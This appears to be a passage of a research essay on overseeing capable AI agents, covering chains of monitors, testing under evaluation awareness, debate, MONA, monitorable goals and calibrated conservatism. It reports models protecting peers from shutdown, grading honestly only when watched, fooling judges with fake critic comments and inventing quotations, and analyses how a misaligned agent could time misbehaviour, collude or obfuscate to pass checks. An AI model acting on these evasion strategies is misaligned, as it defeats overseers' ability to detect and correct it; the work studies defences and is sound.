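The last column assumes that errors are independent and that each new agent starts with a 10% chance of a bad goal.

With 90% recognition, the firm would need 1,000 clean episodes to get the chance of a bad goal down to 0.9%. The firm also doesn't know which row of the table applies. If one bad agent in ten recognises every watched episode, the chance of a bad goal never falls below about 1.1%, however long the record.

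If the monitor wrongly flagged 1% of episodes, only 37% of good agents would get through 100 episodes with a clean record. The firm would soon start excusing flags, including some that were correct.

### An agent that chooses when to misbehave

*AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) analyses a similar argument about a coding assistant. The argument starts from a 50% chance that the assistant is misaligned and assumes that a misaligned assistant writes insecure code in 1% of its tasks. After 1,000 clean tests, the chance of misalignment is below 1 in 20,000. The paper calls this a naïve safety case because the argument assumes that a misaligned assistant misbehaves at a fixed rate.

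Suppose instead that the assistant cannot tell tests from real use but can choose its rate of misbehaviour, *p*. If it passes 1,000 tests, the company will use it 10,000 times. It gains 1 each time it misbehaves in real use and nothing otherwise, so it maximises

(1 − *p*)^1000 × 10,000*p*

The assistant does best by writing insecure code about one time in 1,000. It then has a 37% chance of passing the test, and if it passes, it writes insecure code about ten times. Testing therefore catches the assistant more often than not, and makes it behave well almost all the time if it passes.

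By the same reasoning, a bad agent in the firm's example would act on its goal in about 2% of episodes instead of 5%. It would then have a 37% chance of a clean record, and the chance of a bad goal after 100 clean episodes would be 3.9%. If the agent knew the trial would last 1,000 episodes, it would act in only 0.2% of them and still have a 37% chance of passing, so the chance of a bad goal after a clean record would again be 3.9%. A longer trial would therefore leave the firm no more confident that the agent is good, although a bad agent that passed would be less harmful.

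The assistant may also gain something from uses in which it behaves well. Kovařík and colleagues' formula implies that if such a use is worth more than about a thousandth as much to the assistant as one in which it misbehaves, the assistant never misbehaves. It passes every test and stays harmless as long as it cannot tell tests from real use.

Promotion could end the agent's uncertainty about whether it is being tested. In another version of the model, the assistant sometimes sees a sign that appears only in tests or only in real use. If it can expect a clear sign of real use, its best plan may be to behave well until the sign appears. Testing then reveals nothing about its goal, no matter how many tests are added. An agent that has only written code gets such a sign when it is first given another agent's code to judge. The firm can make the sign less clear by including review work in the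 trial from the beginning and not announcing the promotion.

### What passing costs a bad agent

Economists have studied a similar problem in hiring. Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, considers an employer who can see how much education applicants have but not how productive they are. In his example, education does not make anyone more productive. Some applicants are worth 1 to the employer and others 2. The effort and money required for a unit of education amount to 1 for the less productive applicants and ½ for the more productive ones.

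Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less productive applicants would have to spend 1.5 on this education to gain 1, so they don't get it. The more productive ones spend only 0.75 to gain 1, so they get it. The employer can now tell who is productive by their education, because it costs the two groups different amounts. If it cost them the same, both groups would make the same choice.

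An employer learns nothing about individual applicants from a requirement easy enough that both groups meet it, even if one group finds it harder. If the two groups are the same size, and the employer pays 1.5 to anyone with at least 0.4 units and 1 to everyone else, both groups get the 0.4 units. These applicants are worth 1.5 on average, as the employer expects, so the requirement can last indefinitely.

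Rothschild and Stiglitz (1976), in *Equilibrium in Competitive Insurance Markets*, distinguish a separating equilibrium, in which different types of people make different choices, from a pooling equilibrium, in which they all make the same choice. In their model, insurers cannot tell which customers are likely to have accidents. In a separating equilibrium, high-risk customers buy full cover, while low-risk customers accept partial cover at a better rate. High-risk customers reveal their risk by buying full cover because they still prefer that policy. An agent that revealed a bad goal, however, could expect retraining or shutdown, so it has a strong reason to imitate a good agent.

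*On the Convergence of First-Order Methods in Signaling Games* (2026) gives a condition for separation in a version of Spence's game. Applied to promotion, it would be

cost of passing for a good agent ≤ value of promotion ≤ cost of passing for a bad agent

A pooling equilibrium can exist even when the condition holds, so it does not guarantee that the test will separate the agents.

A good agent gives up little by behaving well, while a bad agent gives up the bad acts it would otherwise commit, about five in 100 episodes in the firm's example. If the monitor's job offers more than five comparable opportunities, a patient bad agent will behave well during the trial and wait. A longer trial makes a bad agent give up more, but only if it cannot recognise the watched episodes. If it can, it will behave well only in those.

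*Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) applies these ideas to an AI adviser that may be friendly or hostile. In one of its games, the adviser recommends doors to open, one of which is a trap. The game has no separating equilibrium, because a hostile adviser would copy anything a friendly one could do in the first round to earn trust, then recommend the trap in the second. In the firm's case, the agent writes code in the first round and judges other agents in the second.

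The firm is also in a worse position than Spence's employer, who eventually learns how productive each new employee is and can correct mistaken beliefs about education. When a promoted monitor misses a fault, there may be nobody capable enough to notice.

### A good worker may be a poor judge

Spence mentions promotion within organisations as an application of his model, and remarks in a footnote that the cost of a signal may depend on one kind of ability and not another. Similarly, a clean coding record can fail to show whether an agent would be a trustworthy monitor. Suppose the agent's hidden goal is to protect other AI models from being shut down. Ordinary coding gives it no opportunity to act on that goal, so the chance of a bad goal stays at 10% after any number of clean episodes. As a monitor, it would have an opportunity to act on the goal every time it graded another agent.

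Models have behaved in roughly this way in experiments. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz in which seven models had to assess another model or manage its files, and doing the job properly would lead to that model's shutdown. All seven sometimes protected it. Some raised failing scores above the threshold, and some graded honestly only when they thought people were watching. Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown mechanism in 99.7% of trials when it had a good history with the other model. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused to do the task.

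The wording of the prompts may matter. Google DeepMind had found that models rarely schemed to prevent their own shutdown unless the prompt stressed the importance of their goal. Dawn Song, who led the California study, told Kahn that her team's prompts did not stress this.

*Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, a replication with five models, found an effect in the same direction as the original in most scenarios but could not confirm its size. Gemini 3 Flash's results differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points. The replication also found that models protected a human employee from dismissal about as much as they protected an AI from shutdown, so loyalty among AIs is probably not the cause. A lenient monitor is a problem for the firm whatever the cause. The firm could easily avoid telling the monitor about the consequences of a low score or any history it shares with the agent,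 although a capable monitor might guess the consequences.

Planted faults would expose a careless monitor, since one that misses one fault in ten has only a 0.5% chance of catching 50 in a row. They are less useful against a monitor that intends to excuse one kind of fault, because the firm may not think to plant that kind.

Another objection to step 4 is that an agent's goals may change as it becomes more capable. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* measured behaviour, which is only indirect evidence about goals, and found that it varied with model size and reasoning length. Larger Qwen3.5 models were generally less protective, though not at every step up in size. Longer reasoning made Gemini 3 Flash more protective and Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.2 less so. If the agent will reason for longer as a monitor than it did as a programmer, the firm should repeat the trial at the new setting.

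Further training can also make an old record misleading. The replication tested a small model, OLMo-3-7B, after each of three successive stages of training. The combined rate of protective misbehaviour hardly changed (16.3, 17.5 and 15.1). However, the rate of attempts to move the other model's weights fell from 9.1 to 2.8, while the rate of behaving honestly only when watched rose from 0.7 to 5.0. A firm that tested only for attempts to move weights would have concluded that training was working.

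### When one wrong promotion leads to another

A wrongly promoted monitor might favour agents that share its goal. Errors in the chain would then be correlated, which would affect whether the chain recovers after an error. The chances of at least one wrong promotion would still be 3.5% and 28%, because every monitor is good until the first error, so those figures depend only on how often good monitors make mistakes.

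The next table gives the chance that the last of four promoted agents has a bad goal. In the bottom row, a bad monitor rejects candidates until it finds one that shares its goal.

| How a bad monitor judges the next agent | Bad agents recognise no watched episodes | Bad agents recognise 90% of them |
|---|---|---|
| As well as a good monitor would | 0.9% | 8% |
| It approves every agent | 1.0% | 8.1% |
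| It approves only agents that share its goal | 3.5% | 28% |

In this example, a bad monitor that approves every agent does little lasting damage, because 90% of new agents are good. The chain fails to recover only when a bad monitor selects agents that share its goal.

Selecting for a goal is hard. The monitor would have to work out which agents share its goal, and unless the agents find a way to signal to one another, it faces the same ambiguities as any other observer. It would also have to reject about nine candidates in ten. A good monitor would reject fewer than one in ten, so the firm might notice the difference. Many bad goals also give a monitor no reason to select. For example, an agent that wants approval for itself gains nothing when another such agent is promoted.

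A monitor and an agent can share blind spots without any such motive. A chain made of one company's successive models would be especially exposed to this, since Goel and colleagues found that judges favour models that make mistakes like their own. They also found, across 12 pairs of models, that a strong model trained on a weaker one's answers improved more on tasks where the two were less alike. If the firm trains each agent on its monitor's judgements, it therefore has two reasons not to take both from the same family.

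### Safeguards for promotion

Smaller steps should help the monitor understand what the agent does. Suppose the firm makes eight promotions instead of four, and each monitor catches 80% of bad acts instead of half. If bad agents recognise none of the watched episodes, the chance of at least one wrong promotion falls from 3.5% to 1.5%. If they recognise 90% of them, the chance rises from 28% to 43%, because better detection helps little when there are few bad acts to detect, and the firm now takes the risk eight times.

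Small steps might also make each new agent less likely to have a bad goal, if it differs only slightly from one the firm already trusts. Halving the starting chance to 5% would lower the 43% to 24%. The case for small steps under evaluation awareness therefore depends on goals changing gradually with ability, which nobody has established.

Adding monitors is similarly limited when the agent recognises most watched episodes. Three independent monitors that each catch half of the bad acts would catch 87.5% of them. After 100 clean episodes, the chance of a bad goal would be 0.13% if the agent recognised no watched episodes, but 6.6% if it recognised 90% of them. Even perfect monitors would only reduce that 6.6% to 6.2%. Real monitors also share errors, and at the average correlation that Hossain and colleagues measured in their main group of judges, three monitors are equivalent to about two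 independent ones.

Using several monitors helps more when one monitor has already gone wrong. The firm could run three separate chains, with models from different developers, and promote an agent only if all three current monitors approve. One bad monitor could not then promote an agent alone. If each monitor had an independent 8% chance of being bad, the chance that all three were bad would be 0.05%. However, any one monitor could also block a good agent.

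The firm can also keep the earlier monitors in place. The original monitor can go on watching the agent it helped to promote, which is no more capable than before unless the firm trains it further. If that agent's record stops being clean, the firm can reverse the promotion. The original monitor may not understand the stronger agent's code that the promoted agent now reviews, but it can still check the reviews of planted faults, because the firm knows the right answers. It would be little help against the last agent in a long chain, winning only 9% of the time in the earlier example with an 800-point gap.

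Promoting the agent only for narrow tasks is the most direct way to address the change from one job to another. Kovařík and colleagues suggest restricting what an AI receives in real use so that it matches the tests. The firm might let its agent review only the kinds of code it reviewed during the trial, and only a limited number of times. In their model, a misaligned AI that passes 1,000 tests misbehaves about ten times in 10,000 uses, so a promotion that expired after 1,000 reviews would allow about one bad act. This result holds only if the agent cannot tell the job from the trial and the firm can recognise misbehaviour. A stronger agent will also produce kinds of code that were not in the trial, and a narrowly promoted monitor would have to leave those to someone else.

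## Debate and other schemes that set incentives instead of inferring goals

Debate is designed to reduce the need to find out what an agent wants, which is what a monitor in a chain tries to do. Two agents argue before a weaker judge, only one can win, and the rules are meant to make honesty the best way to win. If the rules work, a coding agent that wants correct code and one that wants only approval will both tell the judge about a bug, so the software firm does not need to know which one it has.

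### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed debate as a way of training AI systems. It has five steps:

1. Both agents see a question.
2. Each gives an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the exchange and decides which agent said the most useful true things.
5. Training rewards the winner and penalises the loser by the same amount.

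The two agents can be copies of one model, so that neither is much stronger than the other. After training, the firm can ask a question and use the answer without holding a debate.

In one example, the question is where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge had not thought of passports but can assess each point once somebody raises it. Switching answers counts as conceding, so Alice would have lost if she had changed to Hawaii instead of answering Bob. This rule keeps debates short, because the agents follow one line of argument instead of listing every consideration.

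*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar debate about software. One agent submits a large change to a program, and the other claims that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first agent defends the function by tracing it step by step. The second disputes one step, a call to a library. The first cites the library's documentation, and the second replies that the firm runs a different version of the library. The judge now only has to check which version is installed, and the firm's small monitor could do that without understanding the rest of the code.

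### How much a weak judge could decide

Irving and colleagues support the idea with a result from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time or memory a computer needs to solve them. They replace the human judge with a fast algorithm *H*, and assume that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. On its own, *H* can settle only the questions that it can answer quickly. If one agent supplies an answer, *H* can also settle questions whose answers are quick to check. A second agent that can object extends the range again, and so does each further reply. For a question *q*, Alice wins if

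there is an *x*₀ such that for every *x*₁ there is an *x*₂ … such that *H*(*q*, *x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, …) = 1

where Alice chooses *x*₀, *x*₂ and so on, and Bob chooses the others. If the number of statements can grow in proportion to some power of the question's length, debate can settle every problem in the class PSPACE. These are the problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. They include perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

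Counting primes shows how a judge can check a large computation with little work. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are among the first 2²⁰ (about a million) numbers. She gives the total for each half of the range, and the judge checks that they add up. If her overall total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to it. Alice then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits, they disagree about a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done 20 additions and one test instead of a million tests. If Alice's total was right, Bob never has a wrong half to point to.

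Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, because real agents have limited computing power and do not play perfectly. The splitting method also fails for processes that involve chance. Alice could describe a simulation in which every random event is plausible by itself but the whole sequence is extremely unlikely, and Bob would have no single false step to point to.

They also ran a small experiment. A judge trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters could see the whole digit. One named the true digit and the other committed to a false one, then they took turns revealing pixels until the judge had seen six. The honest debater won 88.9% of the time, even though the liar counted as the winner if any of the nine possible lies succeeded. When the liar did not have to commit to one lie in advance, the honest debater won only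 74.4% of the time. The debaters could choose misleading pixels but could not make them up, so the honest debater had an easier task than it would in an argument in words.

### Do the debaters have to be honest already?

Sceptics object that debate presupposes what it should produce, because somebody has to give the debaters the goal of finding the truth. Defenders reply that the debaters only have to be good at winning, since the theorems assume that they are capable but not that they are honest. The defenders concede that many of the theorems prove honesty is a winning strategy without proving it is the only one, and that training may not find the honest strategy. They also agree that the judge must want the truth. This is reasonable to assume of a person, but trusting an AI judge requires some other basis, such as evidence that it is too weak to scheme.

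Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether incentives override instructions. A model called Alice solved mathematics problems, a copy called Bob criticised the solutions, and a weaker model judged whether Alice's final answer was correct. Some versions of Bob were told to confirm correct solutions and criticise only real flaws, while others were told to make the strongest case against Alice. After training, both kinds behaved the same way, looking for any objection that might succeed.

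In another test, the researchers told Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and she sometimes wrote that she was supposed to be wrong. After training, she ignored the instruction and reached about the same peak accuracy as usual.

This partly supports the defenders. Alice also learned to ignore the instruction when she trained without a critic, so the result does not show that debate has any special advantage. Kenton and colleagues call the instruction a relatively mild test and leave goals learned in training to future work. An agent with such a goal might lose a debate on purpose when losing served that goal. Training would discourage this if it happened often, but would have little effect if the agent did it once in a million debates.

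### Collusion, lies and the judge's understanding

Debate also assumes that the agents do not cooperate against the judge. Within the game, they have no reason to cooperate, because one agent's gain is the other's loss. But two copies of an agent may both want something outside the game, such as getting a backdoor into the firm's product. Both would then succeed if neither mentioned the backdoor, whoever won the debate. Irving and colleagues also consider an agent that breaks into the computer running the debates and arranges for both agents to win forever. Rewarding both agents when they seem honest would make collusion easier, since they could agree on a consistent lie. The firm could use a critic from another developer, but that critic might be weaker than the agent and miss more.

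Irving and colleagues mainly claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They tested this informally by having people debate whether a photograph hidden from the judge showed a cat or a dog. Each debater could reveal a single pixel. If the honest debater pointed out the cat's green eye, the liar might call it a blade of grass, but would then have to explain why there was no green just above or below it. The researchers found that lying was extremely difficult. But these debaters could see the correct answer, and a single pixel could settle their disagreement.

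Kenton and colleagues' results are less encouraging. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones accurately when they used the correct answers to train him, but he improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the correct verdict. He could therefore recognise the truth much more easily than he could get the judge to accept it. When the researchers weakened the judge by not letting it reason at length, Bob often won by inventing quotations or falsely claiming that Alice had misread the question.

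Whether lying is harder than refuting therefore depends on the judge. Irving and colleagues worry that people may reject a true argument because it conflicts with what they already believe. A judge may also be unable to follow a long debate, even if it can check each statement. It need not follow the whole debate if the agents can narrow their disagreement to one step. A beginner who knows the rules of Go can tell who won a game without understanding the moves. But many questions about code, such as whether a program will be easy to maintain, have no equivalent of a final score.

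### Arguments that nobody can find the flaw in

In the prime-counting example, Bob can always find the wrong half because he has unlimited computing power. A real agent may know that an argument is false but be unable to find the flaw, which researchers call the obfuscated arguments problem.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime but does not reveal its factors. Alice claims it is prime, divides the possible factors into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. Bob knows she is wrong about at least one range. To find out which, he would have to factor the number, and widely used encryption depends on nobody being able to do that. If he guesses, he will probably pick a range that contains no factor, and lose. In experiments that Barnes reported in 2020,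 such arguments also arose without anyone planning them.

The coding agent could do the same by splitting "this program is correct" into claims about 500 functions. The critic might have good reason to think the program fails under heavy load but not know which function is responsible.

One solution is to make Alice write out her whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. But she would then have to explain every line of code in full, and the firm would lose the main advantage of debate, which is that the agents have to explain only the part they disagree about.

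Prover-estimator debate changes Bob's job instead. Alice, the prover, still divides her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each smaller claim is true, rather than having to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She gains in proportion to his error if she is right about the direction and loses in proportion to it if she is wrong.

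Suppose that one of ten claims is false and neither agent knows which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the tenth time, so she gains nothing on average because she doesn't know which claim is false either. Bob can also say that exactly one of the ten is false, so the original claim, which depends on all ten, is also false.

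Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any dishonest Alice, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low without needing much more computing power than she has. They also prove that an honest Alice can win against any Bob if she can answer all her smaller claims and her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of those claims change the conclusion only slightly.

An argument that two thirds of the studies of a drug found it effective is fairly stable, because a majority would remain even if a few studies were wrong. A proof with 1,000 steps that must all be right is unstable, because a 0.1% doubt about each step can add up to complete doubt about the proof. Programs are often unstable in the same way, since one broken function can break the whole program. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that a coding agent supply many overlapping tests, so that the case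 for its code does not depend on any one of them. If the agent cannot find a stable argument, the method rejects its claim even when the claim is true. The firm then loses some good code, which is safer than accepting bad code.

The guarantees may be hard to use in training. The theorem guarantees an honest Alice an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where ρ measures how unstable the argument is and *d* is the number of times she divides it. With ρ = 4, the value for the drug example, and *d* = 3, this is 1/256, although the last round alone can be worth up to 1. The bound on Bob's computing power also grows about eightfold with each extra claim per round. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem by changing the definition of stability. The paper does not test experimentally whether agents would learn to play this way.

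### What experiments have found

The first experiments held debates between agents without training them to debate. In 2024, Khan and others let the debaters read a text that the judge could not see, and found that debates between stronger models helped weaker judges. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the judges' accuracy further. In the same year, Kenton and others also tried tasks without a hidden text, and on these debate did not consistently do better than letting the judge answer alone. A coding agent that has read more of the repository than its monitor is like the debaters with a hidden text. In a chain, however, the agent has usually read the same files as its monitor but understands them better. This case is harder, and it resembles the tasks without a hidden text.

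These experiments also compared debate with consultancy, in which one agent argues for an answer and the judge asks it questions. According to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026), judges were less accurate with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. That condition tilts the comparison towards debate, because the firm would be unlikely to use an agent that was wrong so often.

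*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results from 507 people and several language models. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading a debate. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

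| Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| People, after a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, after a consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people using a weighted vote, after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, after a debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after a debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |

Debate clearly helped people, but their 57.6% accuracy is still poor for an overseer, since guessing would have been right 50% of the time. Carro and colleagues say that the benefit carried over to related questions, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but that rise was not statistically significant. The two language models in the table already knew most of the answers, so they had less to gain. Larger panels of models did not help significantly. In panels of similar models, outnumbered judges who were right abandoned their answer more often than outnumbered judges who were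 wrong corrected theirs. If these results hold more widely, debate would help the person overseeing the first link of a chain more than it would help the AI monitors at later links.

According to Kenton and colleagues' summary of *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), debate between untrained debaters helps a weak AI judge only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

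Kenton and colleagues' own experiment did train the debaters, and this seems to matter a great deal. They compared Alice's progress with and without Bob. The judge was a smaller model that solved 66.7% of the test problems on its own. Trained on the judge's verdicts alone, Alice reached 72.6% and then got worse as she learned to fool the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions included comments written as if they came from the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

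With Bob as critic, Alice reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The two-point improvement is small. The stability is more valuable, because a firm with no correct answers to compare with cannot tell when its agent starts to fool the judge, and so does not know when to stop training.

Debate alone did not stop debaters from fooling the judge. In early trials, Bob wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, because the judge was impressed by length. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words. They expect debaters to learn to exploit the judge unless something restricts them. When they weakened the judge, letting Alice reply to Bob nearly made up for it. All the problems had a definite answer, so the results may not carry over to tasks such as judging whether code is suspicious.

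### What a judge learns about the debaters' goals

A judge learns little about the debaters' goals from a debate that works well. If honesty is the best way to win, an agent that cares about the truth and one that cares only about winning will make the same arguments. This is a pooling equilibrium, as when every applicant can easily meet an education requirement. A long record of honest debating is therefore weak evidence that an agent is fit for promotion.

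Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, point out that many different sets of true statements can win the same debate, which leaves an honest agent some freedom to choose among them. An agent that argues correctly that a bridge is unsafe can choose evidence that also suggests poor maintenance as the cause, although nobody asked about the cause. The judge reaches the right verdict but also picks up a belief the agent wanted it to have. Similarly, a coding agent could win every debate about its own code while making a competitor's code look unreliable.

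The agent's goal matters most when the debates stop. In Irving and colleagues' proposal, the trained agent answers questions with no opponent, so only the habits it acquired in training could keep it from lying. The firm could restore some of the incentive to be honest by later holding debates on a random sample of the agent's work. This would work only if the agent could not predict which work the firm would choose, and cared about losing those debates.

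### Training on smaller questions or weaker labels

Iterated amplification, which Christiano and others proposed in 2018, is a cooperative alternative to debate. A person who cannot answer a question divides it into easier ones, the current model answers those, and the person combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the process repeats with harder questions. Irving and colleagues show that in theory this can solve the same class of problems as debate. However, the person has to think of the right smaller questions, which an opponent would look for in a debate. Amplification needs ten levels of questions to choose the best of 1,024 holiday destinations by comparing pairs, while debate needs two statements, because Bob can name a better place than Alice's. Obfuscated arguments are also a problem for amplification, since an error may lie in a smaller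 question that nobody can answer.

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Leike and others in 2018, also divides the work of judging. People train AI assistants to help them evaluate a task, then use those assistants to train an agent for a harder task. Like a chain of monitors, the method depends on each assistant being good enough for the next step.

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that it will learn the task the labels describe without copying the weaker model's mistakes. The labels cover only cases the weaker model can judge, so the strong model could learn to behave well in those cases and differently in all others. Its training record would look the same as that of a model that behaves well everywhere.

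### Rewards that look no further than the next step

Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an action for the good results it leads to later. Suppose the coding agent writes its own tests before it writes the code. Weak tests are easier for the code to pass, so training rewards the agent for writing them.

Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA) removes this reward. An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems likely to be, before its long-term results are known, and nothing that happens later adds to the score. Weak tests then earn the agent only the score the overseer gives them, and the agent has no incentive to carry out a multi-step plan that the overseer does not understand.

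The overseer therefore does not have to discover the agent's long-term plans. It still has to judge each step, and the agent can still learn to fool it about a single step. MONA also gives no reward for a good plan if the overseer fails to see its value, which is a serious drawback when the overseer is much weaker than the agent. MONA controls what training rewards, so it reduces the incentive to form hidden long-term plans, but it does not show that an agent has none.

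### Making an agent indifferent to its monitor

Almost any goal gives an agent a reason to avoid a monitor that might interfere. *Defining Monitorable and Useful Goals* (Hudson, 2025) proposes a way to change a goal that removes this reason. The agent gets a switch that it can use without penalty to override the monitor. Whether or not it uses the switch, its reward for each action is what it would expect to receive if it took that action and used the switch. It also gets a small bonus for leaving the monitor on.

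If *Q*(*s*, *a*, override) is the total reward that the agent could expect under its original goal, the new reward is

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *Q*(*s*, *a*, override) + δ if it accepts the monitor, or without the δ if it does not

Suppose the coding agent's goal is to pass tests. An obvious special case is worth 10 to it if the monitor is off, but only 4 if the monitor is on and may block the code. A disguised special case takes some effort to write and is worth 9 either way. If the agent had no switch, it would choose the disguise. Under Hudson's rule with δ = 0.1, the obvious special case earns 10.1 with the monitor on and the disguised one earns 9.1, so the agent writes the obvious one and lets the monitor see it. The agent has already received its reward, so it loses nothing if the monitor then blocks the code.

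The rule makes bad conduct visible, which is what a monitor needs, but it does not improve the agent's goal. Nor does it make the agent help the monitor, and the monitor may still misread the agent's reasoning. Hudson's argument is conceptual, and he would want much stronger theory and evidence before relying on it in training. The agent also has to acquire the goal that the rule describes. An agent that only pretended to be indifferent to monitoring would look the same as one that really was, so the firm would still have to infer the agent's goal.

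### Adjusting caution to the rate of mistakes

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, leave the agent's goal and training alone and restrict which of its proposals go ahead. The agent suggests several actions and says how useful each one is. Weaker overseers score each action and a safe default, such as doing nothing. The system then picks the action with the highest value of

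*U* − λΔ

Here *U* is the usefulness the agent claims, Δ is the total difference between the overseers' scores for the action and for the default, and λ sets how cautious the system is. After each action, somebody finds out whether it did harm, and λ changes by η × (harm − α). In this formula, harm is 1 if the action did harm and 0 if it didn't, α is the harm rate the firm will accept, and η sets how large the changes are.

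With η = 0.3 and α = 0.05, λ rises by 0.285 after a harmful action and falls by 0.015 after a harmless one. Nineteen harmless actions cancel one harmful one, so over time about one action in 20 does harm. Overman and Bayati prove that the long-run rate does not exceed the target, even if someone chooses the tasks to cause trouble.

The method was tested on 300 programming tasks. For each task, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote a thorough patch, a quicker one and a minimal one, and it was told to include a security hole in about half of the thorough patches. Ten copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed the patches. With the target rate for choosing a patch with a hole set at 5%, the system chose one 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the tasks. Always choosing the minimal patch solved 12.0%, while always choosing the thorough patch solved 29.0% but included a hole 55.0% of the time.

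The system hit its target, but the reviewers contributed little. If the firm had ignored them and picked the thorough patch at random in one task out of 11, and the minimal one otherwise, it would also have gotten a hole 5.0% of the time and would have solved about 13.5% of the tasks. The same calculation puts the reviewers' advantage over random choice at 1.2 percentage points or less at every target that Overman and Bayati tried. The guarantee depends on finding out about each mistake and having a safe default. It also requires that, for every action other than the default, at least one overseer scores that action differently from the default. Otherwise Δ is zero, and no amount of caution would make the system choose the default. But the difference in scores does not have to be larger for harmful actions than for harmless ones.

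The method did better in text adventure games with moral choices. With a target of 15%, it reduced violations from 21.5% to 12.7% with no loss of reward. However, the violations in these games were identified by a model as strong as the agent. Overman and Bayati also say the method is not well suited to very rare disasters, because it becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

### The schemes compared, and their place in a chain

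| Scheme | Who sets the incentives | What the overseer must know about the agent's goal | What breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | The judge, by choosing a winner | That the agents care more about winning than about any aim they share | Collusion, obfuscated arguments, or a judge that the agents can fool |
| Prover-estimator debate | The judge, together with the estimator's probabilities | The same as for debate | True claims that have no stable argument, or rewards too small to learn from |
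| Iterated amplification and recursive reward modelling | People, with help from earlier models | Nothing directly, but the earlier models must answer honestly | Questions that nobody can divide well, or errors that build up |
| Weak-to-strong generalisation | The weak model, through its labels | Nothing, if the strong model learns the intended task | A strong model that behaves well only where the labels reach |
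| MONA | The overseer, by approving each step | Nothing about long-term plans, if training produces none | Single steps that fool the overseer |
| Hudson's monitorable goals | The designer of the reward | That the agent has acquired the new goal | An agent that only acts as if it were indifferent |
| Calibrated conservatism | Nobody, since it filters actions and leaves incentives alone | Nothing | Harm that nobody notices in time, or a first mistake that is already a disaster |

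A chain of monitors could use debate at every link. One copy of the coding agent would defend its code, another would attack it, and the firm's monitor would judge. Debate had the highest success rate of the four games in the study of nested oversight. The firm could also hold a debate about the promotion, and reward the attacker for producing a task on which the agent misbehaves. The monitor can rerun such a task to check the attacker's claim. If the attacker finds no such task, the agent may be good, or the attacker may share the agent's goal.

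Hudson's rule would help most with the trial before promotion. In the earlier example, a clean record was much weaker evidence when a bad agent could recognise most of the watched episodes. An agent that was indifferent to monitoring would behave the same way whether or not it recognised them, so recognition would not weaken the evidence from its clean record. MONA could sacrifice less performance further along the chain, because each promotion supplies a more capable overseer that can appreciate better plans. Calibrated conservatism, with the older monitors as overseers, could limit the damage from a newly promoted monitor. It needs prompt feedback, which planted faults would supply, though only about the kinds of fault that the firm thinks to plant.

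Combining the schemes carries a risk because debate, amplification and MONA all turn an overseer's verdicts into rewards. An agent trained on a monitor's verdicts may learn to satisfy that monitor without behaving better. The firm should use one monitor to train the agent and another, whose verdicts are never used in training, to decide whether to promote it. The two monitors should also come from different model families, because otherwise an agent that has learned to fool one may fool the other in the same way.
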